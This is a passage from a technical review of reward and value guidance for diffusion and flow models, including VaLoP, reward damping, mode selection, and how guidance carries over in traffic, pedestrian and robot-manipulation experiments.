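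Adjoint Guidance Flow trains a small network to predict the guidance directly, without learning a value function. During training, it runs the sampler to the end, takes the reward's gradient at the finished sample and carries it back through every step to the noisy state. The resulting gradient measures the sensitivity of a single sampling path, whereas the exact gradient averages over all the samples that the noisy state could still produce. For data from N(0, 1) and a linear reward, Kim's formula gives guidance that is 1.4 times as strong as the exact guidance at t = 0.5 and 9 times as strong at t = 0.9.

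Kim checked these predictions on a two-dimensional mixture of three clusters, where the exact value is known. In the value network's training data, the rewarded cluster was in the wrong place and held only 3% of the samples, less than its correct share. As predicted, the network was least accurate at the highest noise, and guidance with it left too few samples in the rewarded cluster. Guidance through the clean estimate pulled that cluster's samples toward its centre, and adjoint guidance put many samples where the base model has almost none.

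The exact value is unknown for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Kim measured how much one guided step raised the score from HPSv2, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. For both the clean estimate and the stitched value model, a step at high noise raised the score less than half as much as a step at low noise.

### Evaluating the value one step ahead

VaLoP, short for "value gradient lookahead and pullback", reduces the error by evaluating the value network at a less noisy state. At each step:

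1. The program takes one trial step of the sampler from x_t to a lower noise level s, which gives the lookahead state x_s = x_t − (t − s)·v(x_t, t).
2. It computes the value network's gradient g_s at x_s.
3. It converts g_s into a gradient at x_t, because x_t is the state that guidance changes. The chain rule gives g_s − (t − s)Jᵀg_s, where J is the derivative of the base model's velocity.
4. It returns to x_t and takes the real step with this guidance added.

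The converted gradient can also be written as

(s/t)·g_s + (1 − s/t)·Dᵀg_s

Setting s = t removes the lookahead and gives ordinary learned-value guidance, while setting s = 0 makes the lookahead state the clean estimate and gives guidance through that estimate. Intermediate values of s trade one method's error against the other's. Kim proves that the mismatch between the two posteriors never increases as s falls, and that this mismatch bounds the value's average error. The bound doesn't cover the gradient, whose error could still rise, so the best s has to be found by experiment.

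This table shows the HPSv2 score for different choices of s on 200 prompts, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the base model and the same guidance strength throughout:

| Where the value network is evaluated | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| no guidance | 0.287 |
| s = t (the noisy state) | 0.358 |
| s = 0.8t | 0.385 |
| s = 0.6t | 0.382 |
| s = 0.4t | 0.369 |
| s = 0.2t | 0.359 |
| s = 0 (the clean estimate) | 0.352 |
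| s = 0.6t, using g_s without converting it | 0.365 |

The theory predicts the peak in the middle. About 70% of the gain over the noisy state comes from the conversion in step 3, and the rest comes from looking ahead.

The conversion requires backpropagating through the base model at every step. To avoid this, VaLoP-Fast trains an additional network to predict the correction −(t − s)Jᵀg_s. The correction depends on the reward only through g_s, so each image generator needs only one such network for all rewards. A new reward still needs its own value network and about half a day of fitting to set the size of the guidance.

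The next table gives results for three rewards on the same base model. Each entry shows the score on the reward that the method steered toward, followed by the score on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain the requested objects.

| Method | HPSv2 / GenEval | Aesthetic score / GenEval | CLIP score / GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 0.286 / 0.694 | 5.35 / 0.694 | 28.8 / 0.694 | – |
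| clean estimate | 0.361 / 0.711 | 5.88 / 0.662 | 34.3 / 0.633 | 54.5 |
| stitched value model | 0.366 / 0.647 | 5.97 / 0.644 | 34.4 / 0.625 | 17.8 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 / 0.726 | 6.17 / 0.672 | 36.0 / 0.725 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 / 0.702 | 6.04 / 0.672 | 35.0 / 0.722 | 15.4 |

VaLoP also beat both older methods on the target reward with the two other generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, for all three rewards. The GenEval scores are at least as encouraging, because the stitched value model lowered them under every reward in this table, while VaLoP raised them under two of the three. Steering for aesthetics still made the pictures less faithful to the prompt with every method, because a better gradient only follows the reward more accurately, and the aesthetic reward doesn't depend on the prompt.

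Kim steered two pretrained robot policies in simulation, SmolVLA on LIBERO (a set of table-top tasks) and π0.5 on 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa. The scoring function here is a critic trained on finished actions, so VaLoP evaluates it at the clean estimate computed from the lookahead state. Kim tried several guidance strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest success rate. Kim chose that strength using the same episodes as the final score, which favours every guided method over the unguided policy. The middle column therefore averages over all five strengths tried on LIBERO.

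| Method | LIBERO, best strengths | LIBERO, mean over strengths | RoboCasa, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 61.4% | 61.4% | 44.6% |
| best of 8 actions | 63.0% | – | 46.7% |
| critic at the clean estimate, with D | 65.3% | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| critic at the clean estimate, without D | 65.7% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Adjoint Guidance Flow | 65.7% | 63.7% | 45.9% |
| VaLoP | 66.3% | 64.3% | 47.4% |
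| VaLoP-Fast | 67.0% | 64.1% | 47.4% |

On LIBERO, following the critic's gradient adds 3.9 to 5.6 points at the best strengths, but only 2.0 to 2.9 points averaged over all strengths. The guided methods differ by less than one point in the middle column, too little to rank them on 1,500 episodes. The method without D, from Zhou and colleagues, omits the factor that keeps the gradient within the data's subspace and performs no worse. Perhaps that factor matters less for robot actions, which have far fewer dimensions than images.

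VaLoP's accuracy also makes it slower on a robot. Producing one batch of SmolVLA actions takes 2.05 seconds with VaLoP and 0.45 seconds without guidance. VaLoP-Fast takes 0.46 seconds, but it first needs two to three hours of training for each task.

### Overshooting within one mode

Correcting the errors above would give the exact gradient of the expected reward, but exact steering requires the gradient of the soft value. *Are we really tilting?* examines what happens when a sampler follows the expected-reward gradient, or something close to it, instead.

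The paper starts from a common approximation, which draws k of the finished samples that x_t could become, averages exp(λr) over them, and uses the gradient of the logarithm of that average. This approaches exact guidance as k grows, but each draw takes extra computation, so k is usually small. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ times the reward of one random finished sample. Over many small steps the randomness averages out, and for a smooth reward the sampler follows λ times the gradient of the expected reward.

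For a Gaussian base distribution, the width of the posterior doesn't depend on x_t. If the reward is quadratic, the expected reward then differs from the reward at the clean estimate only by a constant, so the single-sample approximation, guidance through the clean estimate and a perfectly trained regression network all give the same gradient.

The earlier example with base distribution N(0, 1), reward −(x − 2)² and λ = 0.5 meets these conditions. At t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, the possible finished samples follow N(0, 0.5). The expected reward is −4.5 and the reward at the clean estimate is −4, but they have the same slope, so both give the guidance term of 2 calculated earlier instead of the exact 4/3.

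Following the error through a whole run takes a change of variables. Let y be the noisy state divided by its standard deviation under the base model, and let

c = (1 − t)/√((1 − t)² + t²)

This is the correlation between the noisy state and the finished sample, and it rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The clean estimate is c·y. With a deterministic sampler, the base model alone leaves y unchanged, so only guidance moves it:

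- Guidance through the clean estimate: dy/dc = 2 − c·y
- Exact guidance: dy/dc = (2 − c·y)/(2 − c²)

Both equations have simple solutions. Exact guidance ends at y = 1 + y_start/√2, and since y_start comes from N(0, 1), the finished samples have the distribution N(1, 0.5), as they should. Guidance through the clean estimate ends at

y = e^(−1/2) · (y_start + 2∫₀¹ e^(c²/2) dc) ≈ 0.607·y_start + 1.450

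which is N(1.45, 0.37). The general formula in *Are we really tilting?* gives the same numbers.

| Sampler | Distribution | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty for leaving the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | N(0, 1) | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| exact guidance | N(1, 0.5) | −1.50 | −2.69 |
| clean estimate | N(1.45, 0.37) | −0.67 | −3.14 |

The approximate sampler gets a higher reward than the exact one but does worse on the objective that steering is supposed to maximise, so judging by reward alone would make it look better. The paper calls this reward hacking. It occurs here even though the reward has no flaw to exploit, the base model is perfect and there is only one mode.

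The divisor 2 − c² falls from 2 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end, so guidance through the clean estimate is twice as strong as it should be at first and correct at the end. Early in sampling, the clean estimate also responds only weakly to changes in the noisy state, so the gradient keeps pushing for too long. With λ = 2, the final samples have a mean of 2.56, beyond the reward's peak at 2, and a variance of 0.02, whereas the exact distribution has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2.

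People usually tune the guidance strength by hand, which hides part of the problem. At λ = 0.305, guidance through the clean estimate gives N(1, 0.54), very close to the exact answer for λ = 0.5. For the stronger tilt, the guidance strength that best matches the mean gives a variance of 0.31 instead of 0.20. A constant reduction in guidance strength therefore works well for gentle steering but less well for strong steering.

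Drawing more samples also helps, but slowly. *Are we really tilting?* proves that with k draws the result can differ from the single-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k). The paper instead proposes reward damping, which replaces λ with

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λs_t²), where s_t² = σ²t²/(t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

Here s_t² is the posterior variance for a Gaussian base distribution with variance σ². In the example, the divisor 1 + 2λs_t² equals the missing 2 − c², so damping restores N(1, 0.5) without extra computation. For real images, σ is unknown and users have to tune it.

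The image tests used FLUX.1-dev. For a picture of a welder, the reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness outside it. Ordinary guidance removed the welder to brighten the circle, while damped guidance kept him and still reached a high reward. For a picture of a fox in a sweater, the reward was blueness. Ordinary guidance washed out the fox's orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and the background blue. Damping did at least as well as using eight draws per step, with an eighth of the computation. The main comparisons cover only six prompts and were judged by eye.

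The damping formula also assumes a reward that curves downward like −(x − 2)². For a linear reward and a Gaussian base distribution, guidance through the clean estimate is exact without damping, so adding it would make the guidance too weak.

### Choosing between two modes

No adjustment of strength helps when the gradient is zero. *Are we really tilting?* proves this for a base distribution with two equal clusters, centred at −μ and +μ, and a reward of −R for negative samples and 0 for the rest. The share of samples with the better outcome is then:

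- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under exact guidance, which approaches 1 as R grows.
- ½ under the approximation with any finite number of draws.
- 1 − 2^(−n) when the program runs the approximate sampler n times and keeps the finished sample with the highest reward.

The middle result holds because the reward is flat on both sides of its jump, which makes its gradient zero at every sample the program could draw. Guidance therefore adds nothing, leaving the unguided sampler, which is symmetric. Guidance through the clean estimate fails for the same reason.

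With λR = 3, exact guidance sends 95.3% of samples to the better side, and best-of-5 sends 96.9%. The best-of-n share depends only on n, so with λR = 1 it stays at 96.9% for n = 5, while the exact share falls to 73.1%. Best-of-n finds the better mode without matching the tilted distribution.

A step is the hardest case for a gradient, and the paper's broader claim that such guidance cannot select modes goes too far. A reward that rises steadily from one mode to the other gives a useful slope at the clean estimate, as the line 6 + 4x does for the car. The gradient fails when the reward is flat or dips between the modes. One of the paper's tests is closer to practice. Its base model fills the squares of a checkerboard, and its reward is a smooth bump around one point, almost flat elsewhere. The total variance of the samples should have fallen to 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one draw and 1.40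 with eight because many samples stayed on distant squares.

The order of averaging and differentiating explains the failure. At t = 0.5, with modes at −1 and +1, the probability of finishing on the right rises by 1 per unit of x_t at x_t = 0. The expected reward therefore has a slope of R at that point, even though the reward itself is flat at −1, at +1 and at the clean estimate. A network that has learned the expected reward has already averaged over the outcomes, so its gradient points toward the better mode. For λR = 3, that gradient would move the clean estimate to 1.5, past the mode at +1, whereas the soft value moves it to 0.905.

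In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) get the same average without training a network. At each step, they draw a few finished samples that x_t could become, multiply each sample's displacement from the clean estimate by that sample's reward, and average the results. This estimates the covariance in Kim's formula directly, so they don't need the reward's gradient. They tested the method on clusters at −3 and +3, with a reward of 10 for positive samples. The samples ended up in the right cluster, but their distribution had the wrong shape, as one would expect when following the expected reward. A second version with an added term that pulls samples back toward the base distribution came close to the exact answer.

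They also steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward for images that compress well, though this reward has no usable gradient. On a prompt for a lion portrait, the average score over 32 images rose from −14.35 to −5.25, while soft value-based decoding reached −13.54. Each step required four samples, so the method moves computation from training to sampling.

### What a learned value can add, and the data it needs

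Takakura and colleagues' result separates two distinctions that comparisons of learned and written guidance often confuse: whether the guidance is learned or written, and whether the program averages the reward over possible outcomes or scores the average outcome. The second distinction is the one that matters. Their rewards include a simple formula for blueness and a file size, and a written rule like these can be used either way. With a learned value function, the averaging is done in advance, during training.

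In principle, this lets a learned value steer toward one mode over another even when the reward has no slope between them, which a rule evaluated at the clean estimate can't do. For example, it could get a car to pass on the right when both sides look equally safe for the next second. If the network learns the soft value, as in contrastive energy prediction, it can also choose the modes in the correct proportions and avoid the overshoot within each one. A network trained by regression on the reward can steer between modes, but it doesn't get the proportions right or avoid the overshoot.

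The advantage mostly disappears for small adjustments within one mode, such as driving slightly slower. In the Gaussian example, a perfect regression network and the written formula gave identical guidance, and the formula needed no data.

The extra ability depends on having the right data:

- The finished samples should come from the base model itself, for the same kind of prompt or scene. Otherwise the error from the mismatch is largest at high noise, where the sampler chooses the mode.
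- They have to include every mode that matters, with scores. If the recordings contain no car that passed on the right, the network can't learn what happens there.
- There have to be many of them. With two equally likely modes at −1 and +1, the noisy state at t = 0.9 explains only about 1% of the variation in which mode the sample ends in. The network has to find that faint relationship among outcomes that look almost random.

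The last requirement is harder to meet for rare outcomes. If one sample in 1,000 ends in the desired crash, a set of 10,000 scored samples contains about ten examples for learning the early gradient.

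## How each kind carries over to new scenes in driving and pedestrian simulation

The published experiments support weaker versions of two opposing views. People often expect written rules to carry over better when the scene changes but the goal stays the same, because a learned value function depends on scored samples from particular roads, crowds and driving programs, while a rule needs no samples. Others expect learned value functions to carry over better, because a network that takes the whole scene as input could respond to circumstances that no rule's author thought of.

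### Written rules on unfamiliar roads

The argument for written rules is that ten metres is the same distance in every scene, so the gradient of a distance helps in every scene. The formulas that Zhong and colleagues wrote for CTG, and the code that GPT-4 writes for CTG++, need no new scored data for a new road. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, which covers simulated traffic that provokes crashes, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) write that attackers trained by reinforcement learning transfer poorly, while methods that optimise an objective directly transfer better. They base this on a review of earlier work, not on their own experiments.

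A distance written into a rule stays the same in a new scene, but what it implies for safety changes with speed. A car covers a ten-metre gap in two seconds at 5 m/s and in a third of a second at 30 m/s. A rule in seconds would carry over better than one in metres, but an author will write it that way only with motorways in mind. The quality of the rule's inputs can also change. If a network predicts where the other cars will be, its errors on unfamiliar roads make those inputs less accurate.

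Even with perfect inputs, a written rule may not carry over to a new scene. Suppose a rule rewards a car for getting closer to a tested car four metres to its right. If the space between them is open, the gradient produces a cut-in, but if a concrete barrier stands there, the same gradient at the same distance pushes the car into the barrier.

In *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that one written rule can work across many scenes. They trained a base model on Waymo's recordings of ordinary driving to generate the movements of all the road users in a scene. They then wrote one collision cost, which pushes vehicles apart when their outlines come closer than a threshold, and applied it at a fixed guidance strength to 500 scenes outside the training set. In eight-second closed-loop runs, the collision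 rate fell from 2.47% to 1.11%. The share of vehicles leaving the road hardly changed, and the average distance from the recorded paths rose only from 1.01 to 1.11 metres. The rule also removed more than half of the collisions with 25, 10 or 5 denoising steps instead of 50.

That is a good result for a formula with no parameters fitted to the scenes. But an average over 500 scenes doesn't show that the gradient helped in each one, since the rule could have prevented many collisions and caused a few. The test scenes were new recordings, but they came from the same collection as the training scenes and showed a similar kind of traffic.

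Rules that make something happen depend more on the scene than rules that prevent something. Two cars can nearly always stay further apart, but a cut-in requires a car in the next lane at about the right distance. Pal and colleagues chose their 25 test scenes from a set of 1,118 by looking for a nearby car in an adjacent lane for a cut-in, or a car directly ahead for braking. They fixed these criteria before testing either planner, which is good practice, but the results only show how the rules perform in scenes that already contain the situation each rule was written for.

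Huang and colleagues met the same limit with a different method for creating dangerous traffic. Their program predicts several likely paths for every nearby vehicle, finds the most probable one that conflicts with the tested car's expected path, and guides that vehicle along it. The method fails in one of their scenes because no predicted path conflicts with the tested car's. For such cases they propose a pursuit game that doesn't require a predicted conflict, in which guidance alternately moves one car's plan closer to the other and the other's plan away. They illustrate it with individual scenes and give no success rate.

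### When exact forecasts still make driving worse

A distance rule may fail in a new scene because the forecasts of other cars are wrong. In *G2DP*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested guidance for a self-driving car on a difficult part of the nuPlan benchmark, in a mode where the other cars replay their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. They then removed this possible cause of failure by giving the distance functions those paths, which contain the true future position of every neighbouring car.

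The distance functions followed the design of Zheng and colleagues' Diffusion Planner, whose published examples of guidance were individual cases. Yu and colleagues supplied the missing benchmark measurement, and compared the distance functions with a cost grid of their own on the same base model. Higher is better in every column:

| Guidance | Driving score | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Comfort |
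|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.70 | 89.24 | 80.88 | 93.38 |
| distance functions, true futures | 74.74 | 89.88 | 81.14 | 83.25 |
| cost grid | 80.05 | 92.83 | 85.82 | 91.92 |

With perfect information, the distance functions improved collision avoidance by only 0.64 points and reduced comfort by 10.13 points, so the driving score fell by 1.96. Yu and colleagues attribute this to abrupt manoeuvres that the distance gradient causes late in sampling. The cost grid raised the score by 3.35, although it had to predict the other cars' movements.

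It would be easy to read this as a win for learned guidance over written guidance, but the grid combines the two. A network takes the last two seconds of traffic and a map, and predicts the probability that each 25-centimetre square of road will be occupied at each of the next 30 time steps. This part is learned. The program then calculates the cost of a square as

ψ = 0.95 × occupancy probability + 0.05 × route cost

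where the route cost is a written function that is low for squares near the planned route and further along it. To score a plan, the program lays the car's outline on the grid at every time step, averages the 15 most expensive of the roughly 190 squares it covers, and adds up these averages over the plan. The gradient of that total steers the last steps of sampling.

The grid is a cost rather than a value function because it doesn't predict future reward. The network is trained on where vehicles were, not on how a drive turned out. For example, a plan that stops behind a parked van and stays there has zero occupancy cost because it touches no occupied square, but a critic trained to predict progress would give it a low score. G2DP therefore needs its written route term to keep the car moving. When Yu and colleagues removed that term, the car braked too cautiously and the replayed traffic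 hit it from behind more often.

The written part of the formula also accounts for much of the gain. The next table uses the same learned grid throughout and changes only how the program combines the costs under the car's outline:

| Squares that count | Score on the difficult scenes |
|---|---|
| all, averaged | 77.07 |
| the single most expensive | 76.84 |
| the 5 most expensive | 77.73 |
| the 10 most expensive | 79.88 |
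| the 15 most expensive | 80.05 |
| the 20 most expensive | 78.71 |

Using only the square with the highest penalty gives almost the same score as no guidance, and it makes the score depend on small errors in the prediction. Averaging over all the squares dilutes a collision at one corner of the car with the safe squares elsewhere. So even when a network predicts traffic well, someone still has to turn its output into a penalty with a good gradient.

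Yu and colleagues used experiments on these difficult scenes to help choose the number of squares, the weight of the route term, the guidance strength and the guided steps. They report no similar search for the distance functions. Some of the gap may come from that tuning, and the distance functions also lacked the route term. Still, the comparison shows that a distance gradient doesn't help in every scene, even when its inputs are right.

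The grid planner also did well on other collections of scenes without retuning. On interPlan, a set of 335 hand-built scenarios, it scored 61.74 against Diffusion Planner's 52.90. On 411 DeepScenario scenes, which drones recorded in dense city traffic, it scored 81.33 for collision avoidance against 70.34. These tests don't isolate the effect of guidance, because Diffusion Planner is a separately trained model and Yu and colleagues don't report results for their planner without the grid on either collection. Flow Planner, which has no such grid, scored 61.82 on interPlan, slightly more than the grid planner. A version of G2DP that ignores the past movements of other vehicles scored 62.55.

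### Circumstances no author foresaw

The opposing argument is that a learned value function can adapt to a scene because it takes the scene as input. It can respond to a steep staircase or an awkward body position even if nobody wrote a rule for either, but only if its training covered similar situations and the reward reflected failures.

Rempe and colleagues tested this with TRACE, the pedestrian model that they also steered with written losses. TRACE plans a path on the ground, and a second network, PACER, controls a simulated body's joints to follow it. TRACE's map contains no heights, so TRACE alone can't distinguish a flat square from stairs. PACER had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, which also produced a critic, V, that predicts PACER's future reward from the planned path, the person's pose and body shape, the ground nearby and any people on it. Rempe and colleagues steered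 TRACE with V, using exp(−V) as the loss. They evaluated V at the clean estimate, so it needed no further training on noisy paths.

This case favours learned guidance. Writing a rule for the same purpose would require working out which paths a tall or heavy person can follow down uneven steps without falling. The critic had learned something about this from simulated practice, with no extra work.

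In the tests, each person had to reach a waypoint nine seconds ahead. The comparison added the critic to ordinary waypoint guidance:

| Surroundings | Failures, waypoint only | Failures, with critic | Waypoint error, waypoint only | Waypoint error, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slopes and stairs | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.541 | 0.481 |
| obstacles | 0.220 | 0.178 | 1.065 | 0.929 |
| crowd | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.248 | 0.175 |

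A failure is a fall or a collision. Failures were less frequent with the critic in all three settings, and people also got closer to their waypoints, presumably because falls had kept some from reaching them. The reduction was smallest on slopes and stairs, even though the critic had information there that TRACE lacked. The failure rate fell from 0.107 to 0.100, or from about 64 to 60 failures in 600 runs, which is too small a difference to show an effect. Among obstacles, failures fell from about 132 to 107 in the same number of runs, which is more convincing.

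The height map given to the critic may explain part of this. It covers a square four metres wide, centred on the person. People in the test started at 1.2 to 2.0 m/s, so someone walking straight ahead would leave the square in less than two seconds. TRACE plans five seconds ahead, so the critic had no heights for most of the path it was scoring. Replanning every two seconds helps, but by the time a bad staircase enters the square, the person may be about to step on it.

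The test also provides little evidence about unforeseen circumstances. PACER trained on random slopes, stairs, uneven ground and obstacles, and the test used the same types, though the individual staircases were new. Ice, moving walkways or a body carrying a load would have tested whether the critic can handle conditions that its designers left out of training.

Rempe and colleagues ran a separate test of written avoidance rules with the same planner and controller, but without waypoints:

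| Surroundings | Failures, no guidance | Failures, written avoidance rule |
|---|---|---|
| obstacles | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| crowd | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The written rules halved failures among obstacles and removed 85% of them in crowds, while the critic removed 19% and 16%. This looks like a clear win for the written rules, but the tests differ in ways that rule out a direct contest:

- The tasks were different. Among obstacles, people with waypoints failed 22% of the time before the critic was added, against 12.5% for people without waypoints or guidance, probably because a waypoint can pull someone towards an obstacle.
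- The written rules penalise collisions directly, and collisions are a large part of what the failure rate counts. PACER's reward is for following the path, moving like a human and saving energy. A collision only ends the training run, so the critic learned to avoid collisions because they cut off later reward.
- The program guides ten samples and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Without guidance it has no loss to rank them by, so the written rules get the benefit of selection as well as of the gradient. In the critic's test, both sides select among samples.

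The written rule also carried over to a different controller. Rempe and colleagues trained a version of PACER that received no information about other people, and in crowds the avoidance rule cut its failure rate from 0.252 to 0.060. The rule keeps planned paths apart, so it works whichever controller follows them. The controller that could detect other people still did much better. Rempe and colleagues report no similar test for the critic, which had learned what one controller could do.

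### A new planner as the target

Self-driving software changes more often than the roads it is tested on in simulation, so a useful method for generating dangerous traffic should also work against planners that its designers never used. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to achieve this in *AdvDiffuser* with a diffusion model that keeps the background cars realistic and a small critic that steers them towards collisions. Only the critic has to change for a new planner.

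They first trained the critic on nuScenes driving logs. In each scene they chose a random vehicle as the target and replayed its recorded movements, while the traffic model generated the other vehicles from random codes. The critic learned to predict future reward, which is positive when the target collides and negative when the other vehicles hit one another or leave the road. The reward uses a written formula based on distance to measure collisions, so here too the critic predicts a score that people defined.

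A target that replays a recording never reacts by braking or swerving, so the critic had not yet been trained on a planner's reactions. Xie and colleagues therefore updated it during a short "warm-up" against each new planner. Collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 steps. This is evidence that a small critic can adapt quickly, but it did so by training on the new planner, which is a weaker ability than handling an unfamiliar planner from the start.

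The main test attacked a simple rule-based planner:

| Background traffic | Planner's collision rate | Collisions among background cars | Fast enough for live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| replayed recordings | 8.45% | 0.00% | – |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 0.27% | yes |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 5.21% | yes |
| Strive | 10.33% | 0.43% | no |
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 0.94% | no |

Adv-RL trains a network to drive the attacking cars directly. Strive and AdvSim search for a dangerous trajectory separately in each scene, running a planner in the loop for 20 rounds. AdvSim's search caused far more collisions than AdvDiffuser, but AdvDiffuser was faster and produced more plausible background traffic.

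The planner's five collision rates in this table are all multiples of 1/426, which suggests a test set of 426 scenes. In that case, the planner crashed 36 times in replayed traffic, 47 times against AdvDiffuser and 79 times against AdvSim. The critic could account for fewer than the 11 extra crashes between replayed traffic and AdvDiffuser, but the table has no row for the same diffusion model without the critic. Even without steering, generated traffic might cause more or fewer crashes than replayed traffic.

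Xie and colleagues then changed the planner used to tune each attacker. Besides the rule-based planner, they used SimNet and TrafficSim, two neural traffic models that can also drive a car. These are the collision rates when each attacker faced the rule-based planner:

| Attacker | Tuned on the rule-based planner | Tuned on SimNet | Tuned on TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% |
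| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% |
| Strive | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% |
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% |

AdvDiffuser's collision rate did not fall when it was tuned on a different planner, while AdvSim's fell by 13 to 14%. Xie and colleagues present this stability as AdvDiffuser's main strength. But even after this drop, AdvSim caused many more collisions than AdvDiffuser did at its best. Measured against replayed traffic, AdvSim went from 43 extra crashes to 33 and 32, and AdvDiffuser from 11 to 11 and 13. AdvDiffuser's effect was small to begin with, so it had little room to fall, and a difference of two crashes could easily be chance.

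The results don't fit Nie and colleagues' generalisation well either. Adv-RL, which uses reinforcement learning, kept more of its collision rate than AdvSim's direct search did. But for finding a planner's weaknesses, the number of crashes probably matters more than the percentage retained.

The gap was wider against neural planners. When the attackers were tuned on SimNet and tested against TrafficSim, collisions occurred in 31.69% of scenes with AdvSim and 15.49% with AdvDiffuser. The rates were 33.33% and 17.37% when the two planners were swapped. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker does best against a planner built like its own model because it can predict that planner's movements more accurately. They don't report how often the neural planners crash in replayed traffic, so these rates don't show how many collisions the attackers caused.

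Written rules depend similarly on the target if they use forecasts of where it is going. Pal and colleagues' cut-in and braking rules depend less on such forecasts because they steer towards a lane centre or a target speed. The same rules that raised Diffusion Planner's at-fault collisions also raised those of Pal and colleagues' own planner, from 4% to 26%, without retraining. This effect is larger than AdvDiffuser's, but the scenes were hand-picked and the planners were similar. Both are diffusion models trained on the same data, and neither tried to steer around the attacker in the cut-in and braking scenes. A planner that changes lanes to escape would be a harder test of whether the rules carry over.

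### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared learned, hand-written and model-written guidance on one base model. Zhong's group did not test CTG or CTG++ against a trained reward function on the same traffic model. *Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement* (2024) uses GPT-4o to write the cost functions and compares its framework with CTG++ and SceneDiffuser, another diffusion model for traffic, but not with a learned value function.

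TRACE comes closest to a direct comparison, because its critic and written rules steer the same base model through the clean estimate. Running the avoidance rules on the waypoint tasks, with and without the critic, would have shown whether the rules or the critic prevent more failures, and whether the critic still helps when a rule already handles collisions. Adding rules written by a language model would require only a description of the scene's variables and the same set of tests.

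## How each kind carries over to new tasks in robot manipulation

In the driving experiments, the goal usually stayed the same while the roads and other cars changed, but a user of a robot arm may want something different every time. The base model here is a policy, a network that generates the arm's next few movements from camera images and often a written instruction. Most policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and they fail easily when the scene or the request differs from those demonstrations.

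### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose a policy has learned to put an orange on a red plate or a green one. It may then face:

- A new arrangement. The plates have swapped places, so familiar movements have to end somewhere else.
- A new instruction. The user asks for the orange to go on a yellow plate. The movements are familiar, but no demonstration connected them to this request.
- A new skill. The user wants the orange peeled, and no demonstration contains the movements.

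An unfamiliar object, such as a mug, falls between the last two, depending on whether a familiar grasp works on it.

Steering toward the tilted distribution only reweights what the policy might already do, so it can't produce a movement that has zero probability. If 1% of the policy's samples flip a switch, a reward advantage of λr = 4.6 raises that share to 50%. If only one sample in a million does, reaching 50% takes λr = 13.8. Real networks seldom give a movement a probability of exactly zero, but their rare samples of an untaught movement are mostly failed attempts. A frozen policy can therefore handle new arrangements and instructions if it already has the movements they require, but it can't gain a new skill this way.

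### A learned model without a built-in goal

A new goal normally requires a new value function. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, avoid this by learning something that doesn't depend on the goal, which is how the scene will look after the robot acts. Their method works as follows:

1. DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, turns the current camera image into a set of features.
2. A dynamics model takes these features and a proposed action, and predicts the features of the scene at the end of the behaviour.
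3. The user supplies pictures of desired outcomes and, optionally, of undesired ones.
4. The program computes d = log Σ exp(−D_i/σ) − log Σ exp(−D_j/σ), where D_i and D_j are the distances from the predicted features to the desired and undesired pictures.
5. The gradient of d passes back through the dynamics model to the noisy action.

The logarithm of a sum matters when the pictures show different outcomes, such as an open drawer and a pressed button. Adding the distances would steer the arm toward a compromise that achieves neither. With σ = 30 and distances of 60 and 120, the formula gives 88% of the weight to the nearer outcome, so the arm moves toward that one.

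Du and Song tested DynaGuide in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured cubes. The base policy operates one of these more or less at random. Steering it toward a chosen moving part succeeded 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as without guidance. A policy trained to take a goal picture as input did better than DynaGuide when the pictures matched the scene. When the pictures showed the right part in the right position but everything else arranged at random, that policy's success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often.

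Two further tests come close to the boundary between instructing a policy and teaching it a skill. Du and Song removed 99% of the switch-on demonstrations from the policy's training data, and with DynaGuide the policy still turned the switch on in 40% of trials. They then took a publicly available policy that had learned only to handle cups and steered it toward a computer mouse, using a dynamics model trained on 3,648 recordings of people moving mice. Guidance doubled how often the arm went for the mouse. It couldn't supply the grip, which depended on the policy, and this policy can't pick up a mouse, so Du and Song counted attempted grasps.

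### Learning from the policy's own attempts

Other learned methods aim to make a policy more reliable at a task it already knows. A recorded attempt shows only whether the robot succeeded in the end, while guidance needs to know which movements mattered. Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PPGuide*, work this out from the policy's own successes and failures:

1. They run several partly trained versions of the policy and record the outcome of each attempt.
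2. They train a network to predict the outcome from a weighted average of the attempt's moments. To predict well, it has to give large weights to revealing moments, such as a slipped grasp.
3. They label the heavily weighted moments as relevant to success or to failure, depending on how the attempt ended, and all others as irrelevant.
4. They train a small classifier to predict these labels from the observation and the action.

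During sampling, the classifier's gradient pushes strongly away from failure and pulls only weakly toward success. A strong pull toward, say, the final grasp would disturb the approach that has to come first. (The published formula has both signs reversed for a noise prediction, presumably a misprint.)

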